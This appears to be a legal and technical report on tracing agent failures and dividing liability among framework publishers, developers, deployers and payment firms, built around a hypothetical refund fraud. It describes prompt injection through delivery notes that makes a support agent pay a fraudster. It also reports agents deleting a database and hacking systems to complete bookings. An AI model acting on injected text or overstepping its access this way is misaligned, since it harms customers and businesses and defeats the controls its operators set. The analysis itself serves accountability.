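High scores can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. They studied airline and retail service tasks and used replay to look for the action after which success became impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the convention was to label the point where it stopped. On the failures that replay could confirm, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Some published methods still beat such rules on other data, so the research has made progress. The fraudster's refund would also be a clearer case than most, because the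 money left at a definite step.

A model's internal activity may contain information about where a run went wrong that is missing from its written answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the logs. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best method that relied on the model's written answer. To use this technique, investigators would need access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models usually don't give them.

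Even with a perfect score, we would not know which company was at fault. If the failure is traced to the step that requested the refund, the model provider, the software firm or the framework provider could be at fault, because all three had a part in that step.

### The rule can decide who gets the blame

Researchers also define the decisive mistake differently. In Who&When, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and when several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the error and didn't, they blame that component.

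Suppose the shop has one agent that proposes refunds and another, from a different company, that checks them. The first picks the wrong card and the second misses the error. Who&When's rule assigns the fault to the first agent's supplier, while Chen and colleagues' rule assigns it to the checker's supplier, so each company could cite a published method in its defence.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps in one run may pass the Who&When test. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes reporting a set of plausible steps, each with a reason, instead of a single answer. That would suit an accountability investigation better, since a mistake isn't more blameworthy just because it came first. Choosing the earliest mistake is still reasonable for engineers, who need somewhere to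 start repairs.

### When everyone's fault was a cause

The Ash case had unusually good records, including the full chat logs, but the researchers still could not settle who was at fault. They list five candidates: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to commands, and the model provider whose training left the agent open to pressure.

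Shapira and colleagues conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs". People tend to treat the owner as responsible, but the agents often tried to satisfy whoever was pressing them and could not reliably verify who that was. The researchers say psychology, philosophy and law would each approach the question differently, and they do not choose among the three. At a minimum, they want builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve.

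They are too quick to include the framework developers on their list for that reason. They describe the setup's unrestricted command access as a choice they made for the project, so they are mainly responsible for it. The other contributions are harder to rank, for a reason that also applies to the shop.

Suppose the fraudster's delivery notes lead the agent to send another customer's £62 to the fraudster's card. Four controls were missing, and any one of them would have prevented the loss:

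- The framework provider could have made its library ask for approval by default, and a clerk would have noticed the wrong card.
- The software firm could have written the card check.
- The shop could have used a credential that allows refunds only to the original card.
- The payment company could have refused all refunds to cards that had not paid.

Under the "but-for" test, a common legal test of causation, a fault is a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. Here that is true of all four parties' omissions, so each was a cause and the test cannot rank them. Each omission is still a cause even though the party responsible can truthfully say that any of the others could have prevented the loss.

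The test can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the fraudster claims a refund for a parcel that did arrive. The shop's previous software firm had let the agent save a false policy of refunding late parcels without review. The current firm lets delivery notes reach the model unfiltered, and this fraudster's notes say that staff have approved the refund. Either text alone would have made the agent pay.

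If the previous firm had done its job, the delivery notes would still have caused the loss, and if the current firm had done its job, the false policy would still have caused it. Neither fault passes the but-for test, although the shop would have kept its money if both firms had been careful. Better logs would not help in either example, because nobody disputes what happened.

### Can responsibility be calculated?

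Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose measuring each party's contribution. "Provenance" here means a record of where each action came from and which party was behind it. Their formula compares the probability of harm in the actual run with the probability if one party's relevant decisions had been removed or neutralised:

contribution of a party = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

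Suppose the refund fraud had a 90% chance of succeeding as things stood, and no chance if any one of the four controls had been in place. Each party's contribution is then 90 percentage points, so the formula produces a four-way tie.

In the example with two software firms, each firm's contribution is zero, because removing one fault changes nothing. If each text alone would instead persuade the agent only 80% of the time, independently of the other, the two together would succeed 96% of the time. Removing one fault lowers the risk to 80%, so each firm's contribution is 16 percentage points. Together the firms account for only 32 of the 96 points, even though removing both faults would eliminate the risk.

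Besides causation, Hu and colleagues require foreseeability. A party is responsible only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, judged by what an informed party in its role should have known. A framework provider therefore could not escape responsibility by failing to study the risks of its defaults. This requirement is sensible, but the formula treats foreseeability as a yes-or-no question, so it can exclude parties but cannot rank those who remain. All four parties in the refund case could probably have foreseen some kind of refund fraud.

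Under the proposal, all shares of responsibility must add up to 100%. Whatever the parties do not bear goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, certification or compensation schemes. In the two firms' case, this could leave institutions with the whole loss and the careless firms with none. The formula also sets only the ratio between the parties' shares, so it does not determine how much institutions should bear.

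The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe these contributions directly, so investigators would have to estimate them from logs, permissions and reruns. They would also have to decide what "without that party's decisions" means. For a framework provider, it could mean a library that asks for approval or no library at all, and the choice could change the result.

Their experiments tested the narrower question of whether trained monitors could predict from the early part of a run that it would fail. On four sets of tasks, the monitors did much better than guessing. Such predictions could help someone stop an agent in time, but they don't measure any company's share of the blame. In one example, a monitor linked a badly chosen search and a detour to an outside search engine with a high risk of failure. The researchers attributed the search to the developer of a skill (an add-on for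 the agent) and the detour to the platform operator, but these were their own interpretations, not results of the formula.

The proposed record-keeping is more practical than the formula. Before launch, companies would map how their components depend on one another, and each would write down its duties and when it must step in. These records could have shown whether the software firm had agreed to write the card check. If it had, the missing check would be no more of a cause than the other three omissions, but the shop would have a reason to treat it differently.

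Hu and colleagues also divide responsibility into weighted dimensions such as law, ethics and professional practice. They leave people in each field to set the weights, and want the weights recorded openly so that others can challenge them. The weights could break a tie between the four parties in the refund case, but only because people had already decided which kinds of duty matter most.

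## What does current law say about who pays?

Even if the four parties seemed equally responsible, a court hearing the refund case would have to decide which defendants owe money, using laws that mostly predate AI agents.

It is settled that a person or company must answer for what an AI agent does. Solicitors Journal explains that only a legal person, such as a human or a company, can owe duties, be sued or pay damages, and that an AI agent is not one. It is much less clear which person or company must answer. Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on point, so lawyers are reasoning from rulings about chatbots, trading software and hiring tools.

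### The organisation that uses the agent

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, the tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal did not need to ask who had built the chatbot, because the customer had dealt only with the airline.

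The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement, not a tool call. But the same reasoning applies to the shop, because the customer whose £62 went to a fraudster dealt only with the shop and has a contract with it. US agency law, which governs when one party can bind another, supports the same conclusion. Frankfurt Kurnit expects customers to argue that a business gives an agent apparent authority by putting the agent on its website, and that the agent's promises therefore count as the business's own.

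A business may also have to honour a bad deal made by its software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price after one side's system failed. It did so because the programmer of the other side's software had not known of any mistake when writing it. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, casts doubt on whether courts can apply this test to AI agents, which may make choices that no programmer contemplated.

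### The vendor that decides for its customers

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be liable too. Workday sells human resources software with AI features that help employers sort job applications. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The judge found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*. The degree of automation mattered a great deal to that finding.

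In June 2026, the same judge ruled that Workday can be held directly liable for its own conduct under California's discrimination law, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

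No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring tools discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the class hearing is due in March 2027. Workday argues that two different companies built the disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Dividing a product among several companies may therefore help a vendor resist a group claim, as well as making fault harder to trace.

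The ruling would be of limited use in the refund case. US employment discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents, but no equivalent statute covers misdirected refunds. The theory also requires the shop to have delegated a decision. A software firm that runs the shop's support agent might meet that requirement, but the publisher of a free library almost certainly would not, because the shop has delegated nothing to it.

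Services that an agent connects to can also sue its maker. Perplexity's Comet agent logged in to Amazon accounts at their owners' request and bought products for them. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that Comet probably broke computer-access laws because it had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The case then went to an appeals court. If the ruling stands, a user's consent will not protect an agent's maker from a service that has refused the agent access.

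### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California has codified part of the settled position. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has prevented a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the refund case, neither the shop nor the software firm could avoid paying by saying the model had acted on its own.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable, however. The customer must still prove her claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault. Although the software firm could not use "the AI did it" as a defense, it could argue that the shop's credential was too broad.

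It is also unclear whether the statute applies to the publisher of a framework. A library that passes messages between a model and functions may not be an AI system itself, although the agent built with it is. The operator of a hosted platform that supplies the model, the loop and the sandbox would find it much harder to deny developing the system.

Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that AB 316 also does not specify how to divide liability among companies when one company's agent passes work to a second company's agent, which calls a third. Under US product law, the maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a defective finished product unless it helped to integrate the component. Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes someone chose the components in advance, whereas an agent may choose other agents while it runs.

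### Which losses EU product law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes software subject to strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, extend it to software that customers use over the internet, so it covers hosted agent platforms as well as downloaded libraries.

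The directive covers only some losses, though:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

Only natural persons, meaning humans, have a right to compensation. They can also recover financial losses, but only those that result from one of these kinds of damage.

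An EU company in PocketOS's position, whose database an agent has deleted, has no claim under the directive because it is a company and used the data for business. The car rental businesses that relied on the database would have no claim for the same reasons. A driver who arrived to find no car is a natural person, but would have no claim either because they lost only money and time. The customer whose refund went to the fraudster has also lost only money.

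Several of the failures in the earlier sections would therefore fall outside Europe's main new liability law for software. The directive leaves other claims intact, so the victims could still sue under contract law or national negligence rules. The directive would help much more if an agent deleted a family's photographs or a private inbox.

### Component makers and joint liability

Suppose a family pays for an assistant that sorts its photographs. The developer built the assistant on a commercial framework with a flaw like the one in Semantic Kernel, and a malicious caption makes the framework run code that deletes the photographs. A recovery firm restores them for €2,000.

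The developer is liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, even though the flaw was in someone else's component. The framework provider is also liable, because its defective component made the product defective. Their liability is joint and several, so the family can collect the full €2,000 from either company without showing how much each contributed. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. If four companies were tied for responsibility, the same rule would let the victim collect full compensation from any of them, but it wouldn't determine how they should divide the bill.

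A framework provider does not have to pay if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions that product's manufacturer gave the provider. This defence would probably succeed if the framework had worked properly and the developer had let the agent delete files without asking.

Permissive defaults are a harder case. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's instructions, which helps a provider that warned developers to switch on approvals. But they must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a provider can easily foresee that some developers will leave the defaults unchanged.

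A company's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a prompt injection attacker, also helped to cause the damage. Companies can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but that defence does not cover a known weakness that nobody has learned to fix, such as prompt injection. A claimant would still have to show that the product was less safe than people could expect.

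The directive also helps claimants who need logs that other companies hold. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

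### Free and open-source software

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity", so a volunteer who publishes a library is not liable under it. If a company builds that library into a commercial product, the recitals make the company responsible for defects in the library, and the company has no claim against the volunteer under the directive.

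The directive treats free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business, so software does not qualify for the exclusion just because it is free. According to the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive*, the rules also cover open-source software supplied in exchange for money or personal data.

This leaves unclear whether the exclusion covers company-backed frameworks. LangChain gives away its libraries and sells a platform that works with them. A claimant could argue that the free libraries attract customers to the paid platform and are part of the same business. LangChain could answer that developers can download the libraries without paying, registering or using the platform. The directive does not settle the question, so the courts will have to. The exclusion does not cover the hosted platform.

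### EU rules that regulators enforce

Two other EU laws impose duties on framework providers and developers that regulators enforce. Neither creates a general right to compensation, but a breach of either could help a claimant in a claim under another law.

Article 25 of the AI Act covers supply chains for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools but not an ordinary refund agent. The provider of such a system, usually the application developer, must have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. So a developer that built a hiring agent on a commercial platform could insist on documentation from the platform's operator.

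The article exempts anyone who publishes tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. As with the product directive, a commercial purpose can remove the exemption. Under the Act's recitals, the exemption should not cover components that a company makes money from, including by selling support or a related software platform. A developer that built the hiring agent on a volunteer's library would have no right to an agreement but would still have to meet all the provider's duties. If it used LangChain's libraries instead, it could argue that LangChain makes money from them through its platform and so has to sign an agreement.

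Under Article 25, a deploying organisation can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop used its support agent to screen job applicants, it could take on the provider's duties.

These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Solicitors Journal.

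The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, bears more directly on frameworks because it covers most software sold in the EU, whatever its purpose. Manufacturers must assess security risks, supply products with secure default settings and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. They must also check the components they use, including open-source ones, so an application developer cannot just assume that its framework is safe. Under the law as adopted, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of the others from 11 December 2027.

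A company that sells a framework is a manufacturer under this law. An organisation that supports open-source software intended for commercial use, without selling it, is an "open-source software steward" and has lighter duties. It must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited flaws, but it cannot be fined. The Linux Foundation fund that holds the Model Context Protocol seems to be a steward. A hosted platform that customers use only over the internet may fall largely outside the law, which mainly covers products that people install or connect.

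LangFlow's settings page, which let strangers run commands without logging in, would probably not meet the duty to supply secure defaults. It is less clear whether a library may run every tool without approval by default, because the law does not mention agents. If a court decided that this default broke the rules, the product directive would let it presume that the framework was defective, provided that the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

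In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in negligence claims about AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Companies that lose money or business data because of an agent must therefore rely on each member state's law.

### Negligence in common-law countries

In England, Singapore and most of the United States, a victim without a contract would usually have to prove negligence. This means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts consider the technology socially useful.

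The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement of its view of English law in July 2026 (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). The statement does not bind courts. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce considers a duty of care more likely for the developer of a narrow application, who can foresee how people will use it, than for the developer of a general-purpose model. By this reasoning, the firm that built the refund agent is more likely to owe a duty of care than the publisher of a general-purpose library.

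Other parts of the statement are less favourable to framework providers, because a company that actively updates its software to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. The statement cites *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers of open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to its users, because they controlled the code and fixed its bugs. The maintainers of most agent frameworks also control their code and fix its bugs. A&O Shearman calls the link between updates and a duty of care surprising, since it seems to penalise companies for fixing flaws, but notes that failing to release a fix could also be negligent.

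Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable if its system can do more without human input. CoSAI's autonomy levels similarly give developers more accountability as autonomy increases, although CoSAI expressly does not address liability.

English courts will probably look at industry guidance and expert evidence to decide what reasonable care requires. The published responsibility models could therefore matter in court even though nobody has to follow them. Because CoSAI's document contradicts itself, both sides could cite it.

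IMDA's working group of more than 20 lawyers and officials tested negligence law on a hypothetical case. Alice asks a personal assistant agent to book a class that opens at midnight. The file with her details is offline, so the agent hacks the cloud company that stores it and exposes other people's documents. The group agreed that harm from carelessness was foreseeable. But it doubted that the assistant's maker had a close enough relationship with those people to owe them a duty of care, and thought that a hack might be too remote from a personal assistant's normal work. Every company in the chain might also have taken reasonable care, which would leave the victims without compensation. Axios has since reported a similar incident in Australia, where an agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a full fitness class.

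The refund case is easier, because a wrong payment is an obvious risk of letting an agent make payments. Courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. It would therefore help the software firm little to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the fraudster's use of delivery notes.

The framework provider is missing from most of the group's analysis. Its main table puts the "orchestration framework" under the control of the company that builds the agent, as if that company always wrote the framework itself. A working document in the annex is better because it separates the provider of an orchestration layer from the operator that configures and runs it. The provider's possible errors include giving wider access to tools than intended, and the operator's include setting no approval thresholds. The annex lists contract, tort (the law of civil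 wrongs, including negligence) and sector-specific rules for both, but doesn't cover how a court would choose between them.

Singapore also published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The government released version 1.5 in May and updated it in June, according to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026). The framework is guidance, so breaking it does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Minister Josephine Teo says in The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* that it is "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's errors, but that consumer protection laws still apply.

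### Why lost money is hard to recover

In negligence cases, common-law courts readily award compensation for injury and damaged property but are reluctant to do so for purely financial loss. This further limit matters for most agent failures. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a steelworks. The company recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on later batches it could not make without power.

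A misdirected refund is a purely financial loss. Deleted data is harder to classify because courts have not agreed on whether losing data counts as property damage. Even if it does, the weekend's trade that the rental businesses lost would resemble the trade the steelworks lost while it waited for its power to return.

Courts often make an exception and allow the claim if the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant, for example by giving advice that it knew the claimant would rely on. A publisher whose licence disclaims all responsibility is unlikely to have assumed such responsibility. Singapore's courts apply the same test of duty to every type of loss, and the rules vary among US states.

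Victims of financial loss therefore have to rely mainly on contracts. In the PocketOS case, a driver could claim against the rental business, the rental business against PocketOS, and PocketOS against Railway or Cursor. Each claim would be subject to the terms of the contract between those two parties. A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers. The publisher of a free library is usually outside this chain.

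### Do disclaimers hold?

Under the EU's product directive, no contract can limit what a company owes to an injured person. The family with the deleted photographs could recover its €2,000 even if the assistant's terms disclaimed liability. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. A developer can agree to give up its claim against a supplier of software components if that supplier is a small enterprise.

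Limits on liability usually have a better chance of being upheld between businesses. English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It allows other exclusions in standard terms if they are reasonable, and courts consider each side's bargaining power and whether insurance was available. If English law governed the software firm's contract with LangChain, the firm could argue that a £5,000 limit was unreasonable for a £40,000 loss. LangChain could answer that the firm was a business, could have insured itself and had paid only £5,000. The outcome would be hard to predict, but LangChain would have a respectable case.

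A contract generally binds only the parties that signed it, so LangChain's terms cannot take away a claim that the shop's customer has in her own right. A public disclaimer may still weaken her claim, because courts can treat it as evidence that the provider never assumed a duty to her. IMDA's working group worried that every company in the chain could use disclaimers this way and leave consumers with all the risk. Singapore, like England, has laws that restrict unfair terms.

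Warnings can also reduce what a provider pays. Under English law, a claimant who ignored a supplier's instructions may recover less because of its own negligence. Microsoft tells developers to require approval for tools that handle money. A developer who ignored that advice and then sued Microsoft over a bad refund would probably bear much of the loss, even if a court thought Microsoft had been careless in choosing the default.

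The taskforce suggests that a court could also draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant failed to keep relevant information. A software firm that deleted its logs after 30 days might therefore find it harder to prove that its controls were working when the harm occurred.

### Where each party stands

| Regime | Framework provider | Application developer | Deploying organisation |
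|---|---|---|---|
| US employment discrimination law | Unlikely to be liable unless employers delegate decisions to it | May be directly liable if it decides for employers, as alleged in *Mobley* | Liable as the employer |
| California's AB 316 | Platform operator probably cannot blame the AI's autonomy; unclear for a library publisher | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
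| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable for a defective component, unless it is non-commercial open-source software | Liable for the whole product, including its components | Usually not liable unless it built or substantially modified the agent |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 (high-risk systems only) | Must make a written agreement with the developer; open-source tools are exempt unless the publisher makes money from them | Usually has the provider's duties | Takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes the system |
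| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Full duties if it sells the software; lighter duties for an open-source steward | Full duties if it sells the software, including checks on components | Few duties as a user |
| Negligence in common-law countries | Duty uncertain, but more likely if it controls and updates the software | Duty more likely, especially for a narrow product | Most likely to owe its own customers a duty |
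| Contract | Platform operator usually pays up to a limit; publisher of a free library usually pays nothing | Owes what it promised the deploying organisation | Owes what it promised its customers |

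## How should fault be divided when several layers contributed?

These laws identify companies a victim could sue but give courts little help in dividing a loss among them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability across the parts of an agent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points to a partial exception in Colorado, where a new law divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. For most losses, several rules are possible, and the choice among them can decide whether the victim gets any money.

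A hypothetical loss makes the rules easier to compare. The shop now also sells goods for small traders and deducts refunds from the money it owes them. Over one weekend, a fraudster's delivery notes lead the support agent to approve £100,000 of false refunds on sales by one of these traders, a pottery. The support agent passes each refund to the payment company's agent, which sends the money to the fraudster's cards. Nobody can find the fraudster.

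Assume that a court has somehow settled the shares of fault below. Ignore contract limits and the restrictions on claims for financial loss.

| Party | What it failed to do | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the agent library | Require approval for tool calls by default | 20% |
| Software firm that built the support agent | Check that refunds go to the card that paid | 40% |
| Shop | Limit the agent's credential | 30% |
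| Payment company | Make its own agent refuse unfamiliar cards | 10% |

### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this idea into a rule for courts. Under an older test, named after the judge Learned Hand, a court finds a defendant careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Under the 1972 test, the court only has to decide which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it.

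The framework provider is often best placed to fix a flaw in the framework. Suppose 200 projects use a library with a dangerous flaw. If each project has to write its own patch and 90% do, 20 stay exposed. If the provider fixes the library instead, every project that updates gets the fix.

Some developers never update, so 20 projects might stay exposed either way. The clearer gain is in work saved. If a patch takes three days to write and an update takes an hour, the 180 other projects would spend 540 days writing their own patches. One patch from the publisher would cut the total to about 27 working days. Developers are also more likely to do an hour's work than three days' work, and new projects would start with the corrected version. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes the same argument about user error, where one design change spares every user from having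 to be careful all the time.

The calculation reverses when only the developer knows which actions are dangerous. A function called "update record" might correct a recipe in one of the 200 projects and change the dose on a prescription in another. Each developer already knows what the function does in their project, but the publisher would have to investigate all 200 to find out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accepts both sides of this argument. It says that model providers can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than each developer could, but cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular set of tools in a particular setting.

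Knowledge and skill may also belong to different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the companies that supply their models, yet they customise those models for the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they will use a system for, but may know nothing about its weaknesses.

One answer is to apply the test to each precaution instead of the whole accident. The publisher would then answer for the default and the software firm for the card check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar, a register of who controls each layer, so that courts can hold that party responsible for failures there. A register would tell the pottery whom to sue, but it would not divide the £100,000, because all four layers failed.

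If the court makes only one party pay, it will probably choose the software firm, which could have written the card check in an afternoon. The other three parties would then pay nothing and have less reason to be careful next time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more generally that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party exempt from liability will invest too little in safety. In its example, a supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not.

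### Strict liability or negligence?

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it gives a firm much the same reason as negligence does to take precautions that are clearly worth taking. Suppose the card check costs the software firm £1,000 a year and prevents £80,000 of expected losses, while having a person review every refund would cost £150,000 and prevent another £20,000. Under either rule, the firm should write the check and skip the review. The rules differ in who bears the remaining £20,000 of losses. Under negligence the victims do, because the firm was careful enough. Under pure strict liability, where victims need not show a defect either, the firm does, and it will probably add the cost to its price.

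A higher price can reduce harm, because the shop may go back to using clerks if the agent is no longer worth buying. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that a negligence rule can fail to have this effect, because a company that takes reasonable care has no reason to limit how often it does something risky. An advantage of negligence is that victims still have a reason to protect themselves when they can, but this matters little in the pottery's case because the pottery had no control over the agent.

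Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, favours examining the conduct of the people who design, test and maintain AI systems rather than the systems' technical features. This approach would suit the dispute over defaults, since a court could ask whether the publisher considered the risk and what it did about it. But the pottery would have to prove what happened inside a company it has never dealt with. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care software developers should meet.

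Ramakrishnan would let a victim take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something that closely resembles a deliberate wrong or clearly violates what people can legitimately expect of it.

*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) supports product liability, drawing on US law for medical products, where regulation and lawsuits reinforce each other. A Jotwell review of Sharkey's work lists three benefits: lawsuits reveal safety information, companies can insure against them, and courts can apply the cheapest-avoider argument. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, would extend this liability to model developers. Its model bill (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill's stated reason is that these developers know most about their models but use contracts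 to pass liability to customers who can do little to test them. This is a good argument for making developers liable for flaws in a model, but it would not help with the missing card check.

Strict liability may also be less strict in practice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that US product law has moved towards negligence for design defects, so a victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The two rules would therefore lead to much the same argument in court over the publisher's default. The pottery would argue that requiring approval was a reasonable alternative, and the publisher would reply that this would have made the library tiresome to use.

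Ramakrishnan objects more broadly that the threat of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Strict liability partly addresses this, because a company that must pay whether or not it knew of a risk gains less from staying ignorant. The company could still worry that its own research would help victims prove their cases.

### Joint liability or separate shares

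When several parties are liable, a court can limit each one's liability to its own share of the fault or hold them jointly liable, as under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

With separate shares, the pottery can claim £40,000 from the software firm, £30,000 from the shop, £20,000 from the publisher and £10,000 from the payment company. If the software firm goes bankrupt, the pottery receives only £60,000.

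Under joint liability, the pottery could collect £100,000 from the payment company alone. The payment company could then recover £30,000 from the shop and £20,000 from the publisher, but nothing from the bankrupt firm. It would therefore pay £50,000 despite being only 10% at fault. This is the usual complaint about joint liability, which also gives victims a reason to pursue the richest defendant rather than the most careless one. Supporters reply that someone has to bear the bankrupt firm's share, and that it should be one of the careless companies rather than the blameless pottery.

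The companies can share that cost more fairly among themselves. Nguyen and colleagues note that US courts and statutes commonly divide a bankrupt party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The shop would then pay £50,000, the publisher about £33,300 and the payment company about £16,700, and the pottery would still be paid in full.

Another compromise is to apply joint liability only to a defendant with most of the fault, often at least 51%. This works badly for agents because a majority share becomes less likely as more companies contribute, and nobody in the pottery's case reaches 51%.

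Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to each judge two of four invented accidents. In one accident, an AI system deleted a business's data, and the victim had ignored advice to make backups. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the system itself. They then divided it again without the system, because it cannot bear legal fault.

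About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one accident. When they could no longer blame it, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the deployer, in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system. Some had only scaled up everyone's share equally, but in 26 of 95 judgments they gave the victim or user more than a proportionate share.

A user who is blamed may have little money to pay compensation, and blame that moves to the victim reduces the compensation owed. The researchers therefore propose joint liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. They accept that this would burden small developers but think the stronger incentive for safety justifies the burden. Joint liability would not help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

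The experiment found little sign that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. Participants who had learned about a rule with a sharp threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. However, the experiment did not separate the deployer from its suppliers, a division the researchers expect contracts to settle. The results therefore cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a framework provider and an application developer.

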